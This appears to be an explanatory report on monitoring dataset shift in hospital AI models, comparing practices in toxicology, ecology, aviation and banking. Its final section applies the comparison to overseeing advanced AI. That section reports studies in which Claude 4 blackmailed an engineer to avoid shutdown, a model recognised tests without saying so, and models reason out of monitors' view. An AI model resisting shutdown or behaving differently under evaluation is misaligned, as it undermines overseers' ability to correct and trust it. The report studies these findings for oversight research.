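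When a hospital builds its own model, there may be no separate manufacturer to share the work of monitoring it. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, proposed that Congress create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He thinks the government should regulate these models, but not as commercial devices. These hospitals have the most expertise, so they would find it easier than most to meet a duty to monitor their own models.

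In England, a mandatory National Health Service (NHS) standard, DCB0160, requires organisations that introduce health software to appoint a clinical safety officer. The officer must be an experienced, registered clinician trained in managing clinical risk, and oversees a log of hazards and the controls for them. Few other rules name the person responsible so clearly. But risk training teaches people to foresee hazards, and a safety officer would still need a statistician's help to tell whether a model had drifted.

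### How many hospitals monitor their models

Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, analysed a 2023 national survey. Among hospitals that used predictive models, 61% had used their own patients' data to evaluate the models for accuracy, and 44% had used it to evaluate them for bias. Hospitals were more likely to do these local evaluations if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or developed their own models.

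The later survey by Chang and colleagues suggests more activity. In 2024 about four in five hospitals with predictive models said they evaluated or monitored them after introducing them. Both surveys rely on hospitals' own reports, and "monitoring" could mean anything from a monthly calibration report to a conversation with the supplier, so the figures are best read as an upper limit on how many hospitals would notice a modest shift.

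### Do adverse-event reports capture drift?

The FDA stores reports of device problems in a public database. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Handley, Krevat and colleagues read 429 reports about AI devices and judged that the AI might have played a part in 108 (25%). Another 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell.

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined reports on about 950 AI devices. They concluded that the reporting system is not good enough for judging whether these devices are safe and effective. They argue, in part, that the database's categories suit broken equipment better than problems such as covariate or concept shift.

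Better categories would be of limited help, because drift seldom produces an event that someone can identify. Suppose the sensitivity of a sepsis alert falls from 80% to 70%. Among 100 patients with sepsis, it now misses 30 instead of 20, and nobody can tell which ten are due to the drift. A nurse who reports one missed patient is describing an error that looks normal for the system. The decline shows up only in the proportion of patients missed, which a reporting system can't calculate because it doesn't collect the total number of patients with sepsis.

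In August 2026 ECRI extended its problem-reporting network to AI. It asks clinicians to report any incident in which an AI tool may have contributed to an error or created a risk, then investigates and shares its findings with whoever submitted the report. This goes further than the FDA rules for hospitals, which apply only after someone has been hurt. The network is much better suited to sudden failures and recurring patterns, such as the early alarms clinicians noticed in Bern, than to slow drift.

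### The ECRI contract

The FDA has now funded a more systematic approach. ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December that the agency had awarded it a contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Two weeks earlier, ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said at a conference that ECRI was looking for hospitals to help build the monitoring framework. He gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

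ECRI will set up a Clinical AI Advisory Group of American hospitals and plans to analyse 12 months of data from devices in use. The results will appear in public dashboards and evaluation reports, according to Yesil (2026), *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*. ECRI will also test selected devices in its own laboratory, according to a Chinese-language news report by 康 (2026), *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效*. 康 also reports that FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices.

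The project will recruit hospitals until March 2027. If the last hospitals to join then supply a year of new data, the full results can't arrive before the spring of 2028. Yesil describes the project as infrastructure building, not enforcement, which seems right. The published descriptions mention no requirement for manufacturers to correct a device that does badly on a dashboard, although FDA could use its existing powers.

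Twelve months should be enough to reveal differences between hospitals, a poor fit with particular patients, and seasonal effects such as influenza, but it is short for detecting slow drift. In the American veterans' hospitals, the share of patients with kidney injury fell by only about 0.17 percentage points a year. In a group of hospitals with 50,000 admissions a year, chance alone would typically change the rate by about as much between years. ECRI would need to collect data for several years to detect such a slow decline.

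Hospitals that volunteer will probably have good data systems and an active governance committee, and Nong and colleagues found that richer hospitals already evaluate their models more often. If a model does worse in small hospitals that don't take part, the dashboard will make it look better than it is. ECRI could reduce this problem by deliberately recruiting rural and independent hospitals and showing their results separately.

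Research on monitoring methods is still under way. FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* describes the agency's programme to detect changes in inputs, monitor outputs and understand why performance changes. The University of Maryland, which is working with FDA on the evaluation of AI devices, states that no standardised tools or datasets exist for monitoring them after deployment. Two hospitals that both report "no drift" may therefore have done quite different tests.

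### Who has the authority to stop a system

Monitoring is useless unless someone has the authority to act on the results. At the conference, Schabacker asked health systems to decide who has that authority before introducing a tool. Health Data Management separates three decisions: overriding the system for one patient, suspending it across a unit, and declaring it safe to use again. Different people can make these decisions. A nurse can ignore a single alert, but letting a nurse switch off the alert for the whole hospital could do a lot of harm.

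The decision to resume using a suspended model is the easiest to forget. The hospital can first run the model silently, as in local validation, and compare its predictions with what happens to patients. Because staff don't see the alerts, their response can't distort the comparison.

Schabacker also doubted that a nominal human check protects patients. A hospital can require a clinician to look at every X-ray that an AI has read, but it cannot tell from quick glances how often clinicians catch important errors. The hospital has to decide what the reviewer should look for and then audit the reviews. These audits would test the oversight as well as the model, which few of the legal duties require.

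### Can small hospitals do all this?

The strongest objection to these duties is that many hospitals don't have the staff. A small hospital may have no data scientist, and its governance committee may consist of the same few people who run everything else. Nong and colleagues' finding about operating margins suggests that money already matters. The EU lets small manufacturers file simplified documentation, but the July amendment left hospitals' duties in Article 26 unchanged. The Commission must publish guidelines on that article, with particular attention to the needs of small organisations and local public authorities.

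Small hospitals also have too few patients to detect a small decline quickly, and more staff would not solve that. A hospital that gets ten sepsis alerts a month would need seven and a half years to collect the 900 or so required to detect a fall in the share of correct alerts from 47% to 42%. Thirty such hospitals together would need three months. But a collapse in that share would be clear at a single hospital within about two months.

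A shared registry would therefore do what a small hospital can't, but only for shifts that affect many hospitals at once. If the share of correct alerts fell from 47% to 20% at one of the 30 hospitals, the average across all of them would fall by less than one percentage point. To detect this, the registry would have to compare each hospital with the others, and it would again have only ten alerts a month from the affected hospital. That would be enough to detect a fall this large within several months, but not a small one.

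Standard statistical tests, such as the pair that Dolin and colleagues propose, would make results comparable and save each hospital from inventing its own method, but they can't make up for a lack of data. If a hospital has 50 patients with sepsis in a year and its alert catches 40 of them, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 69% to 91%. The hospital couldn't rule out a fall of ten points from the 80% it was promised. A test with a tolerance fixed in advance would at least show that the result is inconclusive, which is more useful to a committee than a reassuring average.

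The supplier could also do this monitoring. Most hospitals with predictive models get some of them from their electronic records company, which could track the same model across all its customers. But the company would be judging its own product, so someone independent should check the results. The American Hospital Association, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health organisations, responded to an FDA consultation on measuring performance with its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025). Medical groups in that consultation mostly wanted manufacturers to do the reporting.

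A fair division of the work would give small hospitals the tasks that need local knowledge and leave the statistics to registries and suppliers. Small hospitals can tell the supplier about a new scanner or laboratory kit, run a few known cases through the system, name the person who may switch it off, and report failures. Before buying, they can follow Schabacker's advice to ask who else uses the device and whether those places are comparable to their own.

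Health systems can also limit how widely they adopt a tool until the data exist. In Britain, draft guidance would restrict five AI tools for prostate cancer imaging to a two-year trial period in the NHS, according to a separate notice on Yesil's site. A trial period puts monitoring at the start, when attention and funding are easiest to find, but shift can begin after the period ends.

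## How do other professions teach the limits of a model?

Most rules for hospitals concern what happens after a model goes into use. Toxicologists and ecologists put more effort into deciding beforehand which cases a model can handle. Aviation regulators want developers to do this too, and to keep checking performance in service. Banks test a model before use and then compare its predictions with actual outcomes.

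### Which chemicals a toxicity model covers

To find out whether a new chemical harms fish, a toxicologist can test it on fish or use a model that predicts the effect from the chemical's structure. Toxicologists call these models QSARs (quantitative structure-activity relationships). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, sets out what regulators should know about a QSAR before relying on it. Its *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) list five items, including exactly what the model predicts, how it works, how well it performs and "a defined domain of applicability".

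A model's applicability domain is the range of chemicals and effects for which it makes predictions with a given reliability. The OECD's 2007 guidance explains this with alcohols. Suppose a toxicologist knows how strongly ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol act as narcotics, and finds that the effect varies linearly with molecular weight. Pentanol is inside the domain because it is the same kind of molecule and its weight is between those of butanol and hexanol. Methanol is lighter than all the known alcohols and octanol is heavier, so both are outside.

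With a narrower domain, the predictions are more reliable, but the model can be used for fewer chemicals. The OECD leaves the choice of width to the user because it depends on the regulatory purpose.

### A test based on distance

Most models use several properties of a chemical, which toxicologists call descriptors, so they need a way to measure how far a chemical is from the ones the model learned from. A common measure is leverage. Way2Drug, a website with prediction tools for drug research, gives the formula as

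h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

Here x is the list of the new chemical's descriptors, and X is the table of descriptors for the training chemicals, with one row for each. With a single descriptor and a straight-line model, the formula becomes

h = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where n is the number of training chemicals and x̄ is their average value. Leverage is therefore smallest for a chemical with average properties and grows with the square of the distance from the average.

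The usual warning level for leverage is 3p/n, where p is the number of descriptors plus one and n is the number of training chemicals. The average leverage of the training chemicals is p/n, so the rule flags any chemical whose leverage is more than three times that average. The OECD's example is a model of toxicity to the fathead minnow, a small fish, built on 86 chemicals. Its one descriptor is log Kow, which measures how much more readily a chemical dissolves in a fatty liquid than in water. The warning level is therefore 3 × 2/86, or about 0.07.

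Suppose the 86 chemicals had an average log Kow of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1 (invented figures):

| | Chemical A | Chemical B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| log Kow | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Leverage | 1/86 + 1²/85 = 0.02 | 1/86 + 3²/85 = 0.12 |
| Compared with 0.07 | Inside | Outside |

The model would produce a toxicity figure for both chemicals, with no sign that the one for B was an extrapolation. With one descriptor and 86 chemicals, the warning level is about 2.2 standard deviations from the average.

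The level is a convention. In the minnow example, 6 of the 86 training chemicals and 2 of the 8 test chemicals exceed it. By default, Way2Drug sets the level so that only 1% of the training chemicals exceed it.

A low leverage doesn't guarantee a good prediction. Esters usually affect fish through narcosis, a general slowing of the body. If an ester has a halogen atom such as chlorine in one particular position, it reacts with the animal's large molecules and is far more toxic. Its log Kow can be ordinary, so it would pass the distance test. The OECD therefore wants toxicologists to consider how a chemical acts as well as its measured properties, and acknowledges that this depends heavily on expert judgment.

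### Judging each prediction

After years of using these principles, regulators found that a valid model could still give predictions they couldn't use. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) therefore adds four principles for individual predictions. The input must be correct, the substance must be within the model's domain, the prediction must be reliable, and the result must suit the regulatory decision.

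Assessors work through a checklist and rate the uncertainty of each item as low, medium or high. If a substance is clearly outside the model's domain, they should normally disregard the prediction. If it is near the boundary, they look more closely, for instance at how well the model did on similar chemicals with known results. A prediction can also be too imprecise to use. If a rule depends on whether a substance's solubility is above 0.10 mg per litre, a highly uncertain prediction of 0.09 doesn't establish whether the substance is above or below that limit. A second edition adds a form for results that combine several predictions.

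The people who need this training are mainly staff at regulatory agencies and the companies that submit predictions to them. In October 2023 two toxicology societies, ESTIV and ASCCT, held a webinar on the framework. ESTIV (2023) announced speakers from the OECD, the European Chemicals Agency and Italy's national health institute. The European Chemicals Agency's slides, hosted by ASCCT, include the line "Valid (Q)SAR model ≠ Valid (Q)SAR result". In a practical guide, the agency reduces the check to three questions: whether the model is valid, whether the substance falls within its domain, and whether the prediction is adequate for the purpose.

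Teaching slides from CADASTER, a European research project on chemical risk, begin with a simpler example. For small x, sin(x) is almost equal to x. At x = 0.1 the error in this approximation is less than 0.2%, but at x = 2 it gives 2, while sin(2) is about 0.91. The example needs only school mathematics, and it shows that a rule can be accurate in one range and useless in another.

Some evidence suggests that a model's applicability domain separates good predictions from bad ones. *Applicability Domains for Classification Problems* (Sushko, Novotarskyi et al., 2010) examined 30 models that predict the result of the Ames test, a laboratory test of whether a chemical causes mutations. Laboratories that repeat the test agree about 90% of the time. The researchers measured how far each compound was from what the models could handle, and used this to select 30% to 60% of the compounds. For those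 compounds, the predictions were about as accurate as the laboratory tests.

The models are less accurate on the remaining compounds than their overall average suggests. Their overall accuracy is 74% to 82%, according to the CADASTER slides. If a model is right for 78% of all compounds and for 90% of the 45% with the most reliable predictions, it is right for only 68% of the others. Sushko and colleagues estimate that using the reliable predictions in place of tests could halve the cost of testing. Their study compared predictions with known results, so it doesn't show whether regulators who check a model's domain make fewer mistakes.

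### Maps that leave places blank

Ecologists have a similar problem when they map something they have measured in only a few places. A model might learn from field sites how the number of plant species depends on climate, then predict that number for a whole continent. Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space*, cite a global map of soil nematodes (tiny worms) that covers central Africa and north-east Asia, although no training data came from either. They propose that mappers calculate an "area of applicability" and show predictions only inside it. They note that chemists already had a similar concept.

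Their test measures the distance to the nearest training site instead of the average one:

1. Put all the predictors on the same scale by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation.
2. Multiply each predictor by its importance in the model, so that differences the model ignores count for little.
3. For each new place k, find the distance dₖ to the most similar training site.
4. Divide by the average distance between training sites, d̄. The result is the dissimilarity index, DIₖ = dₖ/d̄.
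5. Compare the index with a threshold.

The threshold comes from cross-validation, in which the modeller repeatedly holds back some training sites and predicts them from the others. It is the largest index among the held-back sites, excluding outliers. The model's measured accuracy should therefore apply to places no more unusual than those sites.

Suppose a model predicts the number of plant species from temperature (standard deviation 5°C, importance 2) and yearly rainfall (standard deviation 400 mm, importance 1). The average distance between training sites is 2.8 and the threshold is 0.6:

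| | Lowland valley | High mountain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature difference from the most similar site | 1°C, or 1/5 × 2 = 0.4 | 6°C, or 6/5 × 2 = 2.4 |
| Rainfall difference | 120 mm, or 120/400 × 1 = 0.3 | 400 mm, or 400/400 × 1 = 1 |
| Distance | √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5 | √(2.4² + 1²) = 2.6 |
| Dissimilarity index | 0.5/2.8 = 0.18 | 2.6/2.8 = 0.93 |
| On the map | Shown | Left blank |

Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on 972 simulated mapping tasks in Europe, where they knew the true value at every location. Inside the area of applicability, the real error matched the cross-validation error on average. Outside it, the error was considerably larger. In one task with 50 training sites and true values between 0 and 1, the typical error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.44 outside. The places least like the training sites included the Alps and the west coast of Norway.

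In the same task, the disagreement among the model's decision trees, which mappers often present as the uncertainty, didn't match the pattern of the true errors. The spread of a model's predictions may therefore be of little use for judging whether its training data included similar places.

The method depends on how the modeller cross-validates. If the training sites are in tight clusters and the modeller holds back random sites, each held-back site has near neighbours in the training data, so the accuracy looks excellent but applies only to a small area. Holding back whole clusters gives a larger area and a larger, more realistic error.

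In *Estimation of local training data point densities*, Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025) point out that a place can get the same distance score whether it resembles one isolated training site or a dozen. They propose counting the similar sites as well. In their simulations, places inside the area of applicability but with few similar sites often had errors above the cross-validation error. The count also predicted the size of the error better than the distance score did. On a map of plant species in South America built from 703 sites, the western Amazon was inside the area of applicability but had few similar training sites.

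Both papers tested the method mainly on simulated quantities that depended entirely on the model's predictors. Real species numbers also depend on things nobody measured, and Schumacher and colleagues expect the link between familiarity and error to be weaker for them.

The people who make the maps receive the training. CAST, a free software package, calculates a model's area of applicability and comes with a tutorial that has a worked example. A conservation planner can understand a blank patch on the map without knowing statistics.

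### Operating conditions for aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers to state the conditions in which a machine-learning system may operate. For the machine-learning part of the system, engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. EASA (2024) extended its guidance to "Level 2" systems, which make decisions automatically under human oversight. In a paper for a 2026 conference of aviation directors, EASA asks for performance monitoring and for evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain".

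Aviation's formal rules for AI are still developing. In November 2025 EASA opened a three-month consultation on its first proposal, which covers how to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The agency planned a second proposal for 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

An invented domain for a camera system that checks a landing site for people might look like this:

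| Condition | Declared limits | Landing inside the limits | Landing outside the limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Height above ground | 10 to 50 m | 30 m | 30 m |
| Light | Daylight | Noon | Dusk |
| Visibility | At least 1 km | 5 km | 5 km |
| Ground | Concrete or grass | Concrete | Concrete |

The landing at dusk falls outside only one of the limits, but that is enough to stop the crew from relying on the system. A pilot can apply such limits without knowing how the model works.

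A list of ranges can hide gaps in the training data. If the developer collected images at 50 m only over concrete, a landing on grass from 50 m would fall within every range in the table, although the training data had no images of that combination. The OECD warns of the same weakness when toxicologists define a domain by the range of each descriptor. The distance to the nearest training site, which ecologists use, would reveal the gap.

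Developers have to decide which conditions to list, with little guidance. Werner, Christensen and colleagues note in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA makes operational design domains central but doesn't explain how to define them. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023), co-written by an Airbus engineer, proposes building the domain from the parameters of the data. Makers of self-driving cars usually start from driving scenarios instead.

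Software can check during a flight whether a model is operating within its limits. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, researchers at the German Aerospace Center describe flight tests of a camera system that detects people on the ground. In one demonstration, the aircraft broke off its landing because puppets representing people were at the site. The tests suggest that such monitoring can help, but there were too few to show how often it would prevent an accident.

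Pilots will need training too. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the head of training at a Spanish flight school notes that EASA's plans for AI include flight crew training. In the same article, the European pilots' association says that systems are unsuitable for this kind of use if nobody can follow their inputs and decisions. Limits on operating conditions don't fully answer that objection, because a pilot can know when to trust the system without knowing why it reached a particular decision.

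### Model risk in banks

Banks use models for tasks such as deciding whom to lend to and detecting fraud. From 2011, the main American guidance on these models was a document from two federal regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). In April 2026, they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

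The agencies describe three kinds of work that bear on dataset shift. A bank should generally validate a model, including its design, data and limitations, before first using it. If an urgent need requires earlier use, the bank should tell those affected about the limitations and consider restricting the model's use. Once the model is in use, the bank should monitor whether it still performs as expected when products, clients or market conditions change. The bank should also compare the model's predictions with actual outcomes.

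A bank model is limited mostly by its purpose. Suppose a model predicts which customers will fail to repay a loan for a new car. Using it for small-business loans falls outside that purpose, even if the applicants' incomes and debts look much like those of car buyers. Regulators don't forbid this, but they advise further analysis and a review of the bank's controls.

The bank then monitors the loans that fall within the model's purpose. If the model predicts that 40 of 2,000 car loans (2%) will default, and borrowers default independently, the number would typically vary by about 6 by chance, so the bank might investigate at 53 or more. If 62 loans defaulted, people with the same incomes and debts might now be more likely to default, which would be concept shift. In a recession many borrowers get into trouble together, so the number normally varies more than this calculation suggests. The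 bank would also have to wait for the loans to default before it found out.

The guidance emphasises "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts who can get a model changed. They need the right expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing for others to act on their findings. A hospital's governance committee has a similar role, but a nurse who reports odd alerts may have neither the expertise nor the standing. The agencies also expect banks to validate models they buy, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret.

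The new guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, repeats the agency's 2025 clarification that community banks do not have to validate their models every year. It also withdrew the handbook booklet on model risk that had helped examiners and banks understand the older guidance.

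The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. OCC (2026) has since given examiners a framework for what it calls "Super Intelligence", a term that covers systems used in ordinary business such as credit decisions and customer service. The framework's topics include permitted uses, human control, performance monitoring and independent challenge. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, received a set of questions, documents and risk tiers in September 2026.

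The agencies say that the 2026 revision reflects supervisory experience and industry comments. These are a reasonable basis for guidance, but they don't measure how many losses validation prevents. A comparison between banks would be hard to interpret because the banks that validate most thoroughly also tend to be large, with more staff to catch errors in other ways.

### Limits before use and checks afterwards

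The clinical checklist in the 2021 letter relies mainly on staff noticing changes after a model is in use, although it also recommends local validation before a move to a new setting. The other professions divide the work differently:

| Field | Limits set before use | Check on the model in use | Likely to miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicology | A range of chemicals | An assessor reviews each prediction | Chemicals that act in an unusual way |
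| Ecology | A maximum distance from the training sites | The map leaves out unfamiliar places | Influences nobody measured |
| Aviation, as proposed | Operating conditions | Performance monitoring | Combinations nobody tested |
| Banking | A purpose, after validation | Staff compare predictions with outcomes | Problems that outcomes haven't yet revealed |
| Clinical checklist | Local validation for a new setting | Staff report changes and odd predictions | Modest declines |

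Toxicologists can rely on a boundary drawn in advance partly because a chemical that is toxic to minnows in a standard test this year will be toxic in the same test next year. Borrowers and patients change, and so do the decisions that banks and doctors make about them. A boundary based on inputs would miss much concept shift, as warnings about single patients do.

Hospitals could still borrow the idea for unfamiliar patients. The checklist asks clinicians to report patients unlike those their service usually sees, but the relevant comparison is with the model's training data. If a model was trained on patients in a city teaching hospital, a farm worker may be ordinary to a rural doctor but far outside the model's domain. The doctor can't know this unless the developer publishes details of the training data, as the OECD expects developers of toxicity models to do.

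The evidence is stronger for drawing boundaries than for asking staff to watch for change, since both Sushko's and Meyer and Pebesma's comparisons found larger errors outside the boundaries. But these studies measured the models' errors, not the decisions people made with the predictions. A boundary also helps only if people have something better to use beyond it. A toxicologist can order a laboratory test and an ecologist can collect more samples, but a doctor at night may have only their own judgment.

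## What does this suggest for teaching overseers of advanced AI?

A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, responds to almost any request. An AI agent uses such a model to carry out a task in many steps, for instance by editing files and running programs. Many of the people who oversee these systems are not statisticians, so the clinical guidance on dataset shift looks like a natural starting point for teaching them. But the guidance makes five assumptions that fit a sepsis alert better than they fit an agent:

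| Assumption | Sepsis alert | General-purpose model or agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The task stays the same | It always predicts sepsis | Users set a new task with each request |
| The overseer can judge the answer | A doctor can examine the patient | The work may be too long or too specialised to check |
| Outcomes become known | Doctors usually settle the diagnosis | Some faults stay hidden, and some tasks have no single right answer |
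| Suppliers announce updates | FDA expects device labelling to describe them | A supplier can change the model without notice |
| Change comes from outside the model | New patients, tests or treatments | Agents also change what other agents read |

None of the five holds perfectly in hospitals either. Clalit's model, for example, predicts outcomes that take a year to arrive.

### When the task keeps changing

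A toxicologist can place pentanol between butanol and hexanol, but there is no similarly simple scale for comparing a new request to an agent with earlier requests. The closest equivalent to dataset shift is a change in how people use a model. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Claude 4's training against harmful behaviour consisted almost entirely of chat conversations without tools. That had been enough for models that people mostly used for chat. But when researchers gave Claude 4 tools and placed it in fictional workplace dilemmas, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues now think the gap in the training was largely responsible.

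They tried to close the gap with further training. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option, averaged over three such tests. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Extra training | Amount | Unethical choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 22% |
| Cases like the test, in which the assistant resists temptation | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar cases, in which the assistant also explains its values | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
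| More of the same | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on cases like the test lowered the test score but didn't reduce misconduct in separate automated audits of other situations. Training on the advice conversations, which resembled the test much less, gave better audit results. An overseer who saw only the 1% in the fourth row would have thought the problem was nearly solved. Developers of clinical models make the same mistake when they test a model only on held-back patients from the hospital where it was trained.

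Lindsey (2026), who works on the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". This training is meant to make a model act as its developers intend, but Lindsey reports that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Training can generalise well to new conditions. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents designed training to correct ten known faults, such as deception. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer simulated conversations and on larger models. All ten faults already had public tests, though, so the result may not extend to faults that nobody has described yet.

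This means that overseers need to learn which situations a supplier tested. If they know only that the model passed its safety tests, they know little about how it will handle a new kind of work. Claude learned better from reasons than from examples, but Kutasov and colleagues trained only models, so their results don't show that people do too.

A model may also behave differently when someone is testing it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports internal signs that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes treated a situation as a test without mentioning it.

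### Work that the overseer can't easily check

In 2023 a New York lawyer submitted a brief that cited six court cases ChatGPT had invented. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) uses the case to show how a review can fail when wrong answers look like right ones. The lawyer could have looked up the citations, but several thousand lines of code from an agent are much harder to check.

Overseers can read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but this may become less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A course that taught overseers to look for warning signs in written reasoning would need regular revision.

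Another aid is a second AI system that checks the first. Hospitals already use these "AI judges" to grade another system's output against written criteria, because clinicians can't read everything that AI now writes. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) reports that one company's system drafts notes for more than a million patient encounters a week.

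Judges are especially weak at noticing omissions, such as a missing instruction in an AI-written note to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study in which eight judge designs did little better than chance at telling complete notes from notes with a fact removed. Overall agreement with clinicians can hide this weakness. If clinicians consider five of 100 notes unsafe and a judge passes all 100, it agrees with them 95% of the time but catches none of the unsafe notes.

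A judge can also drift. Its developer may update the underlying model without changing the product's name, or the hospital may revise the grading criteria. In an audit of three commercial note-writing systems, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

If the judge's scores change, the hospital has to find out whether the judge or the system it grades is responsible. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend having the judge grade a fixed set of notes that clinicians have already labelled, and having clinicians review a random sample of new notes. Together the two checks suggest where to look:

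| Judge's grades on the fixed notes | Clinicians' ratings of new notes | Where to look first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same as before | Same as before | No sign of a problem |
| Different | Same as before | The judge |
| Same as before | Worse | The note-writing system, or the patients |
| Different | Worse | Both |

The fixed notes can't show whether the judge grades notes about new kinds of patient accurately, so clinicians also have to compare its grades on the new notes with their own. If clinicians find more missing instructions while the judge's scores stay level, the judge isn't detecting the increase.

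The risk grows when a team uses the judge to improve the system. If the team tries 50 versions of its instructions and keeps the one with the highest score, it may be choosing the version whose errors the judge fails to detect. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore want people who didn't help build the judge to test each such change on cases not used in development. They acknowledge that the evidence is still new, and 19 of their 66 references are preprints. In its discussion paper on generative AI, FDA also asks how to evaluate an AI system that supervises another.

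Some faults come to light only by accident. Bajaj examined 36 public incidents and judged that 53% had raised no alarm until someone complained or carried out an audit or manual review. This is weak evidence, because one independent researcher assembled the collection, and it mixes very different failures, such as invented citations and the British Post Office's faulty accounting software. The collection also can't include failures that nobody has discovered, so the true share of silent failures could be higher.

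Overseers of coding agents have an advantage over clinicians because they can test code within minutes, whereas a hospital may wait months to learn whether a prediction was right. This advantage depends on the tests measuring what the team wants.

### Updates that users don't see

General-purpose models usually run on a company's computers, and people reach them over the internet. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine such companies disclose. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a list of which version each general name currently refers to. The name "deepseek-chat", for instance, stayed the same through ten documented releases over 19 months. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in the published safety evaluation.

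One person scored the companies, although a co-author checked the evidence. A lack of disclosure doesn't show that a company secretly changed its model. Better disclosure is feasible. Replicate, a hosting company, labels each version with a code computed from its contents, which anyone can use to check that the version is the same.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for changes directly by monitoring 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months. An endpoint is one model as offered by one company. They found 37 suspected unannounced changes, 34 of them in models that anyone can download and host, so hosting companies probably made most of the changes, not the models' developers. The rate was 2.2 changes per endpoint per year at one host, Fireworks, and 0.8 at another, Chutes.

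The method is cheap because it doesn't ask the model to do any work. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The researchers repeatedly send the single letter "x" and record the logarithms of the highest probabilities. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers average them over an earlier and a later set of responses and calculate

S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

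where n is the number of different tokens, and āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the earlier and later averages for token i. Suppose three tokens had averages of −0.70, −1.50 and −2.60 before and −0.73, −1.44 and −2.66 after. Then S = (0.03 + 0.06 + 0.06)/3 = 0.05. To see whether chance could explain this, the researchers shuffle all the responses into two random groups many times and count how often S is at least as large.

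Hourly requests for a year would cost about 14 cents at the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, against $146 and $332 for two older methods. In the laboratory, the test could detect a single step of extra training. But like a monitor of clinical inputs, it can't determine whether a change matters to users. It also works only where the company reveals the probabilities, as companies did for 23% of the endpoints on one large marketplace. False alarms also add up, as they do when a hospital tests many inputs. Anyone who tested 189 endpoints daily at the usual 5% significance level would expect about nine false alarms a day.

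Users would struggle to notice some changes. A company could answer one request in ten with a cheaper model, as *API-TAIL* (2026) describes, and no single response would reveal it. If the advertised model made errors in 5% of answers and the substitute in 20%, the overall error rate would rise only to 6.5%. The paper proposes a statistical test for such substitution but doesn't show that the practice is common.

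The model can also stay the same while the product around it changes. In March and April 2026, people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that its work had got worse. LeadDev, a site for engineering managers, lists three causes:

| Date | Change |
| --- | --- |
| 4 March | Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make responses faster |
| 26 March | A bug repeatedly discarded the agent's earlier reasoning during a session |
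| 16 April | A new instruction limited its text between actions to 25 words |

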